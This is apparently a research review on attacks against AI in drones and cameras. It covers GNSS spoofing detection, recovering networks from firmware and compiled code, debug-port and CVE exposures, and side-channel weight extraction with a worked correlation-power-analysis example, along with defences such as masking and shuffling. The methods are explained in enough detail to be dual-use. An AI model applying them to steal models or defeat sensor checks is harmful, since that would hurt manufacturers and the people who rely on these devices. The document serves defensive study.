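Lidar can serve as a cross-check on a drone's camera only if the software keeps their measurements separate and reacts when they disagree. If it blends them, a false depth can still influence the result. Cross-checking matters for the umbrella attack, where a depth sensor could reveal that the drone was too close. If that sensor is a stereo camera, an attacker might add stripes to the umbrella to make it seem farther away. Lidar or radar would be a better choice because neither relies on matching two images.

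A camera can also check satellite positioning by measuring how fast the ground moves past. If it measures speed to within 0.2 metres per second, a false drift of 1 metre per second should stand out. An attacker could slow the drift to 0.2 metres per second to avoid detection, but would then need 50 seconds instead of 10 to move the position estimate by 10 metres. The check works poorly over open water, where the camera has few fixed features to follow.

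Silva (2026), in *A Security-Aware Edge Artificial Intelligence Framework for Robust Autonomous Decision-Making*, tested a cross-check on a small drone with a Jetson Nano. It compares satellite, motion-sensor and camera data in a position filter and scores each disagreement. For a single measurement, the score is

ε = (measurement − prediction)² / expected variance

If the normal spread is 1 metre and the gap is 3 metres, ε is 9. That exceeds 6.63, the limit that normal errors should stay under 99% of the time, so the alarm sounds. A gap of 0.1 metres gives an ε of only 0.01, so a slow drift that keeps the gap small is hard to catch.

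The table gives the results from 20 flights of about five minutes for each attack.

| Attack | Detected | False alarms | Delay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| False satellite position | 92% | 4.1% | 180 ms |
| Altered motion-sensor data | 90% | 4.7% | 165 ms |

At its speed limit of 5 metres per second, the drone flies 0.9 metres during the 180-millisecond delay. But Silva added the false drift to the drone's data stream instead of transmitting radio signals, and the short delay suggests that the drift was fast. At Jung and colleagues' drift rate of 1 metre per second, the error after 180 milliseconds would be only 18 centimetres, which is hard to distinguish from ordinary satellite positioning error. The results therefore provide little evidence about an attacker who adds drift slowly.

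The false-alarm rate is also hard to interpret, because Silva defines it only as a share of normal operating conditions. It could mean a false alarm about every 2.4 seconds, if it applies to each check and the drone makes ten checks a second, or on about one flight in 24, if it applies to whole flights.

After an alarm, the drone hovers, and it may return home if the problem lasts more than two seconds. Both responses are safe only if the drone first stops using the false satellite position. Silva acknowledges that the system does not address coordinated attacks on several sensors.

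### Learned spoofing detectors

Other researchers train neural networks to recognise spoofing. Silva lists three learned detectors for satellite spoofing, with detection rates of 85% to 89% and delays of 230 to 250 milliseconds. Silva doesn't say whether they were tested on the same flights, so we can't tell from these figures which method is best.

*Deep Sequence-to-Sequence Models for GNSS Spoofing Detection* (2025) describes detectors trained on software-generated attacks. A high score on such data shows that a detector recognises those attacks, but a real transmitter, a moving antenna and reflections from buildings may produce different signals.

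*Real-Time Bayesian Detection of Drift-Evasive GNSS Spoofing* (2025) warns that detectors trained on labelled examples work less well as attackers change their methods. It proposes monitoring the drone's navigation network instead, which continually estimates how well each possible action will turn out. A change in the pattern of those estimates may reveal a slow drift in the reported position, and the detector needs no examples of spoofing. It should also be tested against attackers who know about it, since they could look for a drift that leaves the estimates looking normal.

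Drones in a swarm can detect false position readings by comparing positions with one another, but this fails if an attacker shifts every drone's reading by the same amount, because the distances between the reported positions stay correct. *Rigid-Covert GNSS Spoofing of UAV Swarms* (2026) examines this attack and proposes checking positions against absolute reference points.

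## Which ports, radio links and files expose the model?

An attacker who reads a device's firmware can often recover the neural network inside it, most easily from an unencrypted model file. Ports, radio links and online accounts matter mainly when they give access to that file. The flaws that researchers have published in real cameras mostly exposed video or let an attacker control the device, and the public records of these flaws contain nothing about the neural network.

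### Ports and chips inside the case

Engineers use debug ports to test a device during development. A serial console accepts typed commands, while JTAG and SWD ports can halt the processor and read its memory. If the manufacturer leaves one open, anyone holding the device may be able to copy its entire firmware, including the model. Huckelberry and colleagues cite experiments by Vasile and colleagues on three Amazon products and on devices from Google, LG, Samsung and Asus. Most microcontrollers have a setting that blocks this access, so an open port is often an oversight.

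A more recent case involves Flock Safety, an American company whose roadside cameras read licence plates. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-47822* (2025), a notice from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, describes a debug interface with inadequate access control on cameras with firmware up to version 2.2. It rates the flaw's severity 6.4 out of 10. GCVE's *CVE-2025-47824* (2025), an entry in a public database of flaws, adds that the same cameras stored their code unencrypted. If Flock had compiled the neural network into that code, the network would be exposed too. In an assessment included in the entry, the US cybersecurity agency CISA listed no exploitation of this flaw as of 30 June 2025.

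Test circuits can leak a network even when no port can read its weights. Chip makers often link a chip's registers into a scan chain, which lets them pause the chip and read its internal state to find manufacturing faults. Jiang, Potluri and Ho, in *Scalable Scan-Chain-Based Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2023), simulated an attacker who uses the chain to read the output of every layer. Layer i multiplies the previous layer's outputs y_{i−1} by weights W_i, adds biases b_i and applies an activation function h. If the attacker can undo h, what remains is

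h⁻¹(y_i) = W_i y_{i−1} + b_i

The attacker knows everything in this equation except the weights and biases. Each new input adds more equations, until there are enough to solve for both.

The test networks read handwritten digits from images of 784 pixels. Each neuron in the first layer therefore has 784 weights and one bias, and 785 random images were enough to copy most of the networks. Twelve of the 14 copies matched the original's accuracy exactly, and the other two lost less than one percentage point. However, the simulated attacker worked at a factory that tests chips and already knew the network's structure. The attacker could also undo the activation function exactly. Many current networks use ReLU, which turns every negative number into zero, so an attacker would get fewer equations from each input and need more inputs.

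Weights are also vulnerable when they travel between chips. *SoK* ("systematization of knowledge"), a 2024 security review by Nayan, Guo and colleagues, describes an attack called Hermes that recovered a whole network, including its weights, by recording the traffic between a computer and its graphics processor. A similar attack might work on an Edge TPU when the network is too large for its on-chip memory. A separate flash chip is an even simpler target because the processor's settings don't protect it. Someone can read it directly unless the manufacturer has encrypted its contents.

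The camera's data line exposes the network's behaviour but not its weights. *Breaking TinyML* reports that this behaviour was enough to train surrogate models.

### Radio links, accounts and updates

Many drones exchange commands and flight data with a ground station in a format called MAVLink. Its second version lets the sender sign each message with a secret key and a timestamp, so the drone can reject forged or replayed commands. Signing is optional and doesn't hide the contents. Without it or some other protection on the radio link, an attacker within range could redirect the drone. The neural network is less exposed, because it runs on the onboard computer, while MAVLink normally connects to the flight controller. That separation disappears if both computers share a poorly protected wireless network.

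The phone app that controls a machine can also make the link between them less secure. *A Measurement Study of Cryptographic Misuse in Embodied AI Mobile Applications* (2026) describes an automated search of 507 apps for mistakes such as a fixed encryption key in the code that pairs a phone with a machine over Wi-Fi. Anyone who extracts a fixed key from one copy of an app has the key for every user of that app.

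Flock's cameras also had a flaw that an attacker could exploit over a network. According to GCVE's *CVE-2025-59403* (2025), the program that handled video on several models let anyone on the same local or wireless network use administrative functions without logging in, including one that ran commands on the camera. An attacker might have been able to copy a model file this way, though the entry lists only command execution, leaked logs and forced restarts. Flock Safety says it issued an advisory to customers about the findings on its licence-plate and audio devices, and registered those flaws in the public database itself.

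404 Media's *Flock Exposed Its AI-Powered Cameras to the Internet. We Tracked Ourselves* describes how journalists watched live video from Flock cameras that were open to the internet. One camera zoomed in on a man on rollerblades and followed him. The video let outsiders see what made the camera zoom in and follow someone, which could help a black-box attacker, though it revealed no weights. A stolen password for a customer's cloud account can give the same view and sometimes control over settings and updates.

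An attacker who can send a device a false update can replace its neural network, and one who only wants to read the network may find it in firmware that the manufacturer offers for download. For *Harvesting Apple's Orchard*, Agyemang, Asante and colleagues (2026) collected 1,137 model and weight files, mostly from system software that Apple distributes publicly. Eleven of the models also had a setting that allows a program to retrain them on the device. This is an intended feature, but it makes an authorised change harder to distinguish from tampering.

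### Unprotected model files

Agyemang and colleagues counted 368 (32%) of the files they collected as containing readable weights, but this figure is rough. For compiled files, their program checked whether a sample of the contents looked like ordinary 32-bit numbers. A sample of one repeated value also passed, and 52% of the weight data they counted this way passed only for that reason. The check would also miss readable weights stored in 8 or 16 bits. The total includes copies of the same network from different Apple products, so 32% is not the share of distinct networks that were exposed.

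Nayan and colleagues searched about 210,000 Android apps released since 2020 and found 16,500 models, about 3,000 of them distinct. They could read 48.8% of all copies but only 33.8% of the distinct models, so unprotected models appear in more apps on average than protected ones. Many of the unprotected models are probably public ones that developers downloaded, so copying them reveals no trade secret. Both counts cover phones, computers and similar products, and the share of unprotected models in cameras and drones could be quite different.

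An attacker who can change a model file can do more damage than one who can only read it. Agyemang and colleagues changed 16 bytes in the weights of an Apple model that predicts whom a user will interact with. The model's answer changed for seven of eight test inputs and became a tie for the eighth. They made the change on a virtual iPhone after removing Apple's restrictions. On an ordinary iPhone the system files are read-only, and the phone checks them when it starts. The researchers saw no further check when a program loaded the model.

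The software that loads a model file is another possible weakness, because it has to rely on the sizes and positions written in the file. If it reads past the end of the data, the program may crash, and some flaws of this kind let an attacker run their own code. Agyemang and colleagues found that loading an Apple model that recognises hand gestures crashed the program in all four attempts on an M2 computer. They traced the crash to a loop that reads 378 rows of weights, and saw no check that the rows fit in the available memory. Apple reproduced the crash but did not treat it as a security flaw, because the program crashes only itself. The researchers agree, and the crash did not expose the network or the device.

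### How a network is recovered from firmware

An attacker who has the firmware must find the network in it, work out its structure and match the weights to the layers. How hard this is depends largely on how the manufacturer stored the network.

If the device uses an interpreter with a public format such as TensorFlow Lite, an attacker can read the model file with free tools. The file contains every operation, connection, weight and scale, because the interpreter needs them to run the network. Some chip makers use their own formats, which hold the same information, but the attacker has to learn how to read them. Studying the interpreter's code doesn't directly reveal the network's structure, because the same function runs every convolution and takes its settings from the file.

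A compiled network has no model file. Each operation has its own code, with its sizes and settings built in, and the weights are stored as long lists of numbers. The code follows the structure of the network, so compiling hides less than it appears to. Earlier tools for recovering networks from compiled code relied on patterns that particular compilers produce, and stopped working well when the compiler changed. Compiling does have one security benefit, which is that the device no longer needs software that parses model files.

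### Identifying operations from their inputs and outputs

Wu and colleagues designed NeuroScope (2025) to work with both kinds of storage. It analyzes the numbers that go into and come out of each operation rather than how the code is written. A convolution produces much the same result on any chip, so the method can work with different compilers and processors.

NeuroScope runs the network under a debugger, finds the functions that do heavy calculation, and records the blocks of memory they read and write. A neural network then identifies each operation from these records, and other networks estimate its settings. For example, if about half the outputs are exactly zero, the operation probably includes ReLU. Wu and colleagues trained these networks on 1.2 million artificial examples covering 12 types of operation. Finally, NeuroScope links two operations when one reads the block that the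 other wrote.

The sizes of the inputs and outputs alone would not be enough to determine a convolution's filter size. A convolution that turns an image 224 pixels wide into one 112 pixels wide might use 3 by 3 or 5 by 5 filters, depending on how much padding it adds at the edges. The input and output values help to tell these cases apart.

The researchers tested four networks on two boards and compared the results with the true structures. They combined ten inputs by majority vote and repeated this 100 times.

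| Board | Network | Operations identified from a single input | Whole structure exactly right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NXP i.MX RT1050 | LeNet-5 (digits) | 98.6% | 100% |
| NXP i.MX RT1050 | ResNet-18 (photographs) | 98.6% | 92% |
| TI SK-TDA4VM | LeNet-5 (digits) | 97.4% | 100% |
| TI SK-TDA4VM | ResNet-18 (photographs) | 99.0% | 99% |
| TI SK-TDA4VM | Char-RNN (text) | 98.9% | 100% |
| TI SK-TDA4VM | LSTM-MNIST (digits) | 96.3% | 100% |

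In every failure, NeuroScope confused two ways of shrinking an image: averaging neighbouring values and keeping the largest. The 92% result is hard to reconcile with the other figures in the paper, because NeuroScope recognised averaging in that network from a single input 85.9% of the time, so a majority vote over ten random inputs should fail less than 1% of the time.

The fifth network came with a third board, the NXP i.MX 8M Plus, whose software is closed. NeuroScope found 58 operations arranged exactly as in MobileNetV2. That is plausible for an image classifier on a small device, but the researchers couldn't confirm it because they had no access to the original network.

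NeuroScope's main limitation is that it cannot trace individual operations inside an accelerator. Wu and colleagues got around this by hiding the accelerator from the software, which then ran everything on the ordinary processor. This workaround fails with TensorRT, Nvidia's software for running networks on its Jetson computers, because TensorRT has no such fallback. The current tool would be of little use against the many drones that carry a Jetson. NeuroScope also needs debugging access, does not support transformers (the design behind most language models), and recovers a network's structure but not its weights.

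### Reading compiled code with a language model

*NeuroDeX* (Li, Meng and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that recovers both the structure and the weights, but only from compiled networks. A general-purpose decompiler first turns the machine code into code closer to an ordinary program. When the sizes of the data aren't enough to identify what a function does, a language model (GPT-4o in the main tests) uses the code to choose from a list of operations. The tool also runs the program to trace how the operations connect and to copy the weights from memory.

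Some settings are easy to find in the code. Repeated multiplication by 0.020408, which is 1/49, suggests that the operation averages squares of 7 by 7 pixels. GPT-4o sometimes got the arithmetic wrong, and once inferred a square of 17 by 17 from 0.00591716, which is 1/169, instead of 13 by 13.

The tests covered 96 programs made from 12 networks with two compilers, TVM and Glow. NeuroDeX identified 99.2% of the operations in the TVM programs and 97.6% in the Glow programs. After corrections, the copies of the 88 programs without quantization gave essentially the same answers as the originals. A person had to check the code for about half of the mistakes in identifying operations. With GPT-4o mini as the language model, NeuroDeX identified only 31% to 37% of the operations in three Glow programs, compared with at least 97% with GPT-4.1. Newer language models would probably make fewer mistakes.

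The eight quantized programs matter more for small devices, and NeuroDeX did worse on them. On average, its copies chose the same category as the original for 72% of images. Agreement was at least 73% when the compiler had used sample data to set scales for individual layers, but fell as low as 26.4% when it used one scale for the whole network. A network with the right structure that the researchers trained from scratch on the same 5,000 images agreed with the original at most 0.6% of the time.

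An attacker who only wants a working copy can run the original program unchanged, so these figures don't mean that quantization protects a network from copying. Converting the stored integers back to ordinary decimal numbers matters for retraining the network or calculating gradients. NeuroDeX can read the integers, but to convert them it needs the scales, which the compiler has often merged with other multiplications. Li and colleagues tested NeuroDeX on x86 and 64-bit Arm processors, so it is unclear how well it would work on a microcontroller.

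A later paper found a flaw in the evidence for the tool BTD. For TVM, 57.9% of the data used to train BTD also appeared in its test set. When retrained without the overlap, BTD identified only 55% to 80% of operations on average, depending on the compiler and its version.

### Why laboratory attacks often fail on real products

Nayan and colleagues tried several published attacks on models from real apps, and only the simple search for unprotected files worked. One tool, ModelXtractor, copies a model from an app's memory after the app has decrypted it, and had previously defeated three layers of encryption. The researchers tried it on ten encrypted models but recovered no complete, usable copy. Some apps blocked the tool, and others never ran the model because they first required a phone number from a particular country or a local bank account.

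DeepSniffer, which infers a network's structure from memory activity, reproduced its published results but failed on the real models because its log files were incompatible. ML-Doctor, which copies a network by sending it queries, could not load any of the eight models that were in the right format.

These failures are only weak evidence that the models were safe. They came mostly from file formats, old hardware and registration requirements, and the researchers gave up on a tool if they couldn't make its code work within a week. Someone who wants the model from one valuable product can spend months adapting a tool, or open a bank account if registration requires one. But the results suggest that such attacks are hard to repeat across thousands of products, whereas collecting unprotected files is easy to automate.

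In *SoK*, a later review of AI on phones, Huang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) similarly conclude that many attacks depend on strong assumptions about how developers deploy their models, but that the available defences are also incomplete.

### What a stolen network is useful for

A competitor can use a stolen network without paying to collect data or train it. But the file alone may not be enough. Nayan and colleagues point out that the thief also has to learn what the inputs and outputs mean, often by studying the app around the model. For example, a network that sorts vibrations into five numbered categories is hard to sell if the thief doesn't know which number means a broken bearing.

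A stolen network also helps an attacker design adversarial examples. With the weights, the attacker can run a white-box attack without a surrogate. Even the structure alone can help. Wu and colleagues built two surrogates for the network on the closed NXP board, one with the structure that NeuroScope had recovered and one with a different structure, ResNet-50. The table shows the accuracy of the board's network on images altered to fool each surrogate, with three limits on the size of the changes. Its accuracy on the unaltered images was 74.4%.

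| Structure of the surrogate | Limit of 0.01 | Limit of 0.1 | Limit of 0.3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Recovered by NeuroScope | 61.2% | 37.6% | 23.0% |
| Different (ResNet-50) | 63.8% | 49.9% | 35.6% |

The recovered structure made a large difference only when the pixel changes were large. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a limit of 0.1 allows changes of about 26 levels out of 255, which people could probably see. The comparison may also exaggerate the value of NeuroScope, since an attacker could have guessed that a small image classifier was MobileNetV2.

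Agyemang and colleagues show how a copied model lets an attacker experiment without alerting anyone. They converted 155 of Apple's compiled models into files that standard tools can run, then tested altered inputs on their own computer. Adding invisible characters changed one text-message filter's decision on 13 of 20 messages. An attacker might not need this trick, because Apple's message filters labelled eight or nine of ten unaltered, manually written phishing messages as ordinary transactions. The researchers checked only the models' labels, not where a phone would put the messages.

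The same recovery tools can help defenders. For example, a company that buys a camera can use them to check its built-in network for a backdoor. One method searches for a small pattern that makes the network assign almost any image to the same category. This search is much easier with access to the network's weights. An attacker can run the same search to find and use a backdoor that someone else planted. Encrypting the model makes the search harder for both, so a buyer who wants an independent check may need the manufacturer to give the tester a readable copy and proof that the device runs the same version.

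## Can a model be stolen by measuring the chip's power use or emissions?

A chip's power use and radio emissions can reveal a neural network's weights, but nobody has yet used them to copy a complete trained network of realistic size from an edge device. Researchers have recovered individual weights and early layers from microcontrollers and Nvidia Jetson boards. The threat matters most when a manufacturer has encrypted the firmware and closed the debug ports, because otherwise an attacker can far more easily read the unprotected model file.

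A chip's power use and radio emissions are side channels, physical by-products of computing that reveal what the chip computes. A trace is a recording of a side channel during one inference.

### How bit counts reveal a weight

A neuron multiplies each input by a weight and adds the product to a running total. Each step is

z′ = w·x + z

where z is the old total, x the input, w the weight and z′ the new total. The chip stores z′ as a row of bits. Its power use at that moment depends slightly on how many of those bits are 1, or on how many change when z′ replaces z. If 16 (10000 in binary) replaces 15 (01111), all five bits change, although only one bit of the new total is 1.

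The attacker knows the input x and wants the weight w. They record power traces for many inputs and then try every possible value of w. For each guess, they calculate the total that each input would produce and count the 1s in its binary form. The guess whose counts rise and fall most closely with the measured power is probably right. Cryptographers developed this method, correlation power analysis, to extract secret keys.

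Suppose the running total starts at 0, the weight is either 3 or 5, and the attacker measures the power (in arbitrary units) for three inputs.

| Input | Measured power | If w = 3 | If w = 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 5.1 | 3 = 00011, 2 bits set | 5 = 00101, 2 bits set |
| 3 | 7.0 | 9 = 01001, 2 bits set | 15 = 01111, 4 bits set |
| 5 | 5.9 | 15 = 01111, 4 bits set | 25 = 11001, 3 bits set |

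The correlation between the predicted counts p and the measurements m is

ρ = Σ(p − p̄)(m − m̄) / √[Σ(p − p̄)² × Σ(m − m̄)²]

where p̄ and m̄ are the averages. It is 0.996 for a weight of 5 and −0.09 for a weight of 3, so the attacker picks 5.

A weight of 10 would fit too, because doubling a binary number only moves its bits one place to the left. The ambiguity disappears once the old total is not 0, so an attacker can guess the first two weights together. Brosch, Probst and colleagues (2026), in *Influence of Parallelism in Vector-Multiplication Units on Correlation Power Analysis*, did this on a programmable chip, where loading the next input also hid the first weight. With 8-bit weights, they had to compare 65,536 pairs.

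After finding a weight, the attacker can calculate the running total for every input and move on to the next weight. Once they have all the weights in a layer, they can calculate the inputs to the next layer.

Real traces contain noise, so an attacker always needs more than three. With N traces, a wrong guess typically has a correlation of about 1/√N by chance. If the right guess has a true correlation of 0.001, the attacker needs well over a million traces to recognise it.

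### One multiplication at a time

Lejla Batina and colleagues applied this method to neural networks in 2019 with an attack called CSI-NN. According to Brosch and colleagues, Batina's team recovered a whole network from a processor's emissions, identifying the activation functions by how long each one took. The traces were fairly easy to read because the processor calculated one product at a time.

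In *Guess My Weight*, Fillo, Mikulec and colleagues (2026) recovered all 32 bits of a weight with a 99% success rate, using only 171 traces from the target microcontroller. But they first recorded 50,000 traces with known weights to learn how the chip's power use varied with the bit count. They used the same board for both steps, whereas a real attacker would have to learn on one device and attack another. They also recovered only the first of 67 weights. With too few traces, the attack often returned the true weight divided by 2, 4 or another power of two, the same ambiguity as in the example above.

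Accelerators are harder to measure because they calculate many products at once. Brosch and colleagues varied the number of multiplying units on their chip and measured its total power use. With one unit, about 20,000 traces revealed the first two weights, but with eight or more, 100,000 traces revealed none. All the units received the same input, so their power use rose and fell together, and a wrong guess at a weight could fit the total better than any correct one. An attacker would then need a small probe that picks up the emissions of only a few units.

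### From the Edge TPU to Jetson boards

TPUXtract, an attack on Google's Edge TPU, recovers a network's structure but not its weights. It identifies one layer at a time by comparing the chip's emissions with those of known layers. Kurian, Dubey and colleagues (2026) used a similar comparison in *No TPU Left Behind* to locate each layer in a trace. An attacker must know the structure to recover the weights by correlation analysis, so TPUXtract could be the first half of such an attack.

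In *BarraCUDA* (2023), Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues recovered weights from the graphics processors of two Jetson boards. They assumed the attacker knows the network's structure, can open the device and has a second board of the same type. On the second board, the attacker runs networks with known weights to learn which moment in a trace corresponds to which weight. The researchers then attacked EfficientNet-B0, an image classifier with millions of weights.

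| | Jetson Nano, 16-bit weights | Jetson Orin Nano, 8-bit weights |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Recording | 10 days | 1 day |
| Aligning the traces | 1–2 days | 1 day |
| Calculating each weight | 6 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Most traces needed | 20 million | 3 million |
| Layers attacked | first two | first |

An attacker records the traces only once, because the same set can be used to recover every weight. The calculation is the slow part. At six minutes per weight, one machine would take about 11 years to recover a million weights. But the work can be split among machines, and a company or a government could afford a hundred of them, which would finish in about six weeks.

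The times assume that the attacker can test one weight at a time. On the Orin Nano, a single instruction multiplies four pairs of 8-bit numbers and adds the products to the total. Guessing four weights together means comparing 4.3 billion combinations. Horvath and colleagues avoided this in the first layer by keeping three of the four inputs at zero. In deeper layers, the attacker would need to find images that produce zeros in the right places, or wait for those zeros to occur by chance. The researchers suggest both approaches but did not demonstrate either.

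*Kraken* (Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues, 2026) attacked the Orin Nano's Tensor Cores, circuits that multiply whole blocks of numbers. The chip multiplies the same weight by 16 different inputs at once. Kraken added up the predicted bit changes for all 16 results, whereas BarraCUDA predicted those of one result and treated the rest as noise. Kraken recovered all 288 weights in the first layer of a small network, again with inputs chosen so that only one weight mattered at a time.

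Kraken also combines measurements from several moments when the chip uses the same weight. In one example, combining three moments identified the weight after 10,000 traces. The paper gives the number of traces usually needed as 300,000 in one sentence and 100,000 in the next, and contrasts this with the millions BarraCUDA needed. However, the BarraCUDA preprint gives an average of 300,000 for 8-bit weights on the same board. The improvement over that average is therefore at most threefold, although Kraken attacked a more parallel part of the chip at a higher clock speed.

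The researchers also placed an antenna one metre from a desktop graphics card, behind glass, while the card ran a language model. For each of three groups of weights, they assumed they knew seven and tried to find the eighth. After 2 million traces, the right value ranked first, fifth and twelfth among 5,106 candidates. This shows that emissions can reveal information about weights from a metre away, but the researchers describe the practical use as limited. A camera or drone would be much harder to attack from outside a fence, because the attacker would not know the other weights or control the inputs.

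### Why a network is harder to extract than a cipher key

The limits of correlation analysis may be a bigger obstacle than time or equipment. In *ML Models Are Not Ciphers*, Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues (2026), three of whom also worked on BarraCUDA, argue that the method works poorly on deep networks. They simulated an attacker with perfect equipment, who reads the exact number of changed bits at every step, and counted the traces this attacker would need.

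| Target | Layers | Weights | Noise-free traces |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AES, a standard cipher | – | 16 bytes of key | fewer than 10, for the exact key |
| Small image classifier | 8 | about 550,000 | 5,000, for a copy of equal accuracy |
| VGG-11 | 11 | about 9.7 million | 20,000, for a copy of equal accuracy |
| ResNet-18 | 21 | about 11 million | more than 200,000 |

Even 150,000 perfect traces did not reveal every weight of the eight-layer network exactly. The attempt on ResNet-18 failed near the end of the network, after calculations that would cost more than $5,000 on rented graphics processors.

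One reason weights in deeper layers are harder to recover is that a network discards information as it works. A classifier reduces thousands of pixel values to a few scores, so the numbers in its deeper layers vary less than those in a cipher, which scrambles its data so that every step looks random. Correlation analysis needs this variation to test guesses of a weight. If an input to a neuron is always 0, every guess of that input's weight predicts the same total, and no number of traces can show which guess is correct.

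Ordinary photographs worked much better than random pixels, which produced little variation in deep layers. For each weight in VGG-11, the researchers also had to choose the part of the image where that weight's input varied most. Without this step, the attack failed even with 40,000 traces.

The other reason is rounding. The simulated networks used 16-bit floating-point numbers, which have wider gaps between them as they get larger. Between 8 and 16, the gap is about 0.0078. If the running total is 8, the input is 1 and the weight is 0.5, the new total is 8.5. The next possible weight, about 0.5005, should give 8.5005, but the chip rounds this to 8.5 as well, so the two weights leave identical traces. Neighbouring values gave the same total about half the time for the second weight in a neuron's sum, and almost every time for weights late in a long sum.

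Many edge devices multiply 8-bit integers and add the products in a 32-bit total, which is exact unless it overflows, so rounding during the addition would not hide the weights. Qaiss and colleagues did not test integer networks and acknowledge that they may be easier to extract. Their results therefore apply better to a Jetson running 16-bit networks than to a microcontroller or an Edge TPU. The loss of variation in deep layers should affect both kinds of network.

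Qaiss and colleagues say the number of traces needed grows exponentially with depth. In VGG-11, the attack needed 500 traces for the second layer, 1,000 for the third, 2,000 for the fourth and 5,000 for the fifth. If the number had kept doubling with each layer, the eleventh would have needed about 320,000, but 20,000 were enough to match the accuracy of the whole network. Depth makes the attack harder, but three networks are too few to establish how quickly the difficulty grows.

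### Adding realistic noise

Small amounts of noise raised the number of traces needed for the eight-layer network from 5,000 to hundreds of thousands. The researchers then estimated how noisy the BarraCUDA measurements were by adding noise to their simulation until it gave similar results. The estimated noise had a standard deviation of 850 bits, while the signal, the number of 1s in a 16-bit number, is at most 16.

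In the BarraCUDA test, 12.24 million traces at this noise level revealed 85.8% of an EfficientNet's first-layer weights. The conditions favoured the attacker, because the weights were random and the attacker knew every earlier weight. On a trained network, where the attacker's own errors carried forward, the same number of traces revealed only 33.9% of the first layer's weights and 1.7% of the second's.

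These percentages count only weights recovered with every bit correct, so some of the others may have been close. The noise level is an estimate based on one laboratory's equipment. Better measurements would help an attacker, and Kraken's method of combining results extracts more information from each trace. But Qaiss and colleagues doubt that gradual improvements will be enough to produce a full copy of the model.

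### Why an approximate copy is easier

A copied network usually gives the same answers as the original even if its weights are slightly wrong, whereas a single wrong bit makes a cipher key useless. The eight-layer network classified 84.45% of its test images correctly, and a copy made from 5,000 noise-free traces was about as accurate.

The rounding that prevents the attacker from finding a weight's exact value also makes the mistake harmless. If 0.5 and 0.5005 produce the same total, the copy works equally well with either. Other steps also remove errors. For example, ReLU sets both the right and the wrong totals to 0 if both are negative. When the researchers changed one weight by the smallest possible amount, more than 80% of the totals a few steps later were identical to the originals.

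Correlation analysis can leave the attacker with the wrong sign on every weight of a neuron. If all inputs to the neuron are positive, reversing these signs changes almost nothing except the sign bit, so the attacker can barely tell the two versions apart. In the last layer, this mistake ruins the copied model's predictions for one category, but the attacker can detect it with a few labelled images and reverse the signs again.

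An approximate copy is also good enough for designing adversarial examples, which are images altered to fool a network. Those designed to fool the 5,000-trace copy fooled the original about as often as those made with its exact weights. Recovering only some of a network's layers also has some value. The researchers kept the layers they had recovered, replaced the rest and trained the result on new images. It needed fewer images than a network trained from scratch to come within 1.1 percentage points of the original's accuracy.

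### Was this record in the training data?

Power readings can also reveal information about the people whose data a manufacturer used to train a network. In a membership inference attack, someone who already has a record, such as a patient's scan, tries to find out whether the network was trained on it. If the training data came from patients with a particular disease, a match reveals the patient's diagnosis.

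Membership inference works because networks are often more confident about examples they were trained on. Sanjaya and Mishra (2026), in *Power Side-Channel Membership Inference Attack on Embedded Machine Learning*, looked for this difference in the power use of two microcontrollers, without reading the network's answers. They trained similar networks on similar data, recorded those networks' power traces on a matching device, and used the traces to train a classifier to separate training images from new ones. The most useful part of the trace was near the end, when the chip picks the highest score.

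They measured success as the chance that the classifier ranks a random training image above a random new one, so guessing gives 0.5. The results ranged from 0.58 to 0.91. The best came from a network that no manufacturer would sell, because it had largely memorised its training images and was 93.9% accurate on those but 19.0% accurate on new ones. For a network that reads handwritten digits, the score on one chip fell from 0.79 with 200 training images to 0.57 with 5,000.

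The attacker also has to know the correct label of each image. Measuring power is useful only when the device doesn't reveal its answer, because an attacker who can see the answer could use a much simpler rule and assume that every correctly classified image was in the training set. On the network with the largest gap, this rule would be right 87.5% of the time if half the images were training images, compared with 83.1% for the power attack.

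When only correctly classified images were counted, the score for that network fell from 0.91 to 0.69, which means much of the signal came from whether the network was right. Sanjaya and Mishra found that networks with more ordinary membership leakage usually leaked more through power too. Training on more data and avoiding memorisation should therefore reduce both kinds of leakage, without using more memory on the device or slowing it down.

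### Masking, shuffling and shielding

Masking splits a secret number into random parts. To multiply an input by a secret weight of 5, the chip can pick a fresh random number r, multiply the input by r and by 5 − r, and add the two results later. With suitable arithmetic, neither part alone reveals the weight, so correlation analysis at a single moment can't recover it.

Masking splits each value into two parts, which at least doubles the number of multiplications and requires a steady supply of random numbers. The activation function is harder to mask because the chip has to determine whether the total is negative without recombining the parts. Kurian and colleagues note that effective masking needs special logic circuits, which an existing Edge TPU doesn't have. An attacker can still target a masked chip by combining measurements from the moments when it handles each part, but this takes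 more traces.

Shuffling performs the multiplications in a random order. If a neuron has nine weights, the weight the attacker wants is used at any given moment in only about one trace out of nine. The correlation falls to about a ninth of its original value, so the attacker needs about 81 times as many traces. Adding up the readings from all nine moments can reduce that factor to about nine. Shuffling suits a microcontroller, which calculates products one after another, but not a GPU or TPU, which does many calculations at once and gives the program little control over their order.

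BarraCUDA and Kraken both recommend masking and shuffling, but neither project measured how well they work on a Jetson or how much they slow it down. Metal shielding would keep emissions from reaching distant antennas, but someone who owns the device can remove it. Nvidia acknowledged the BarraCUDA findings and advised users to prevent physical access, but that advice is little help to manufacturers when attackers can buy the product.

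Some protection comes from monitoring hardware that a device may already have. However, the AdvScan detector, which uses power readings to find altered images, does not defend against this kind of theft because those readings could not reveal someone else's passive probe.

### Switching between versions of a layer

Kurian and colleagues designed a defence for the Edge TPU that needs no change to the chip. The developer trains several versions of each layer, with different weights but similar accuracy, and the device chooses one version of each layer at random for every inference. The program also chooses versions at random during training, so that any combination works. An extra term in the loss pushes the versions' weights apart.

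The Edge TPU cannot follow an instruction such as "if the number is 2, use version 2", so in convolutional layers it runs every version, multiplies the chosen result by 1 and the others by 0, and adds the results. These additional computations cause much of the extra time.

The researchers measured leakage with a standard statistical test. They recorded one set of traces with a fixed input and another with random inputs, and calculated

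t = (μ_f − μ_r) / √(σ_f²/N_f + σ_r²/N_r)

where μ is the average reading, σ² its variance and N the number of traces in the fixed (f) and random (r) sets. A score above 4.5 counts as evidence of leakage. Switching versions increases the variance and so lowers the score.

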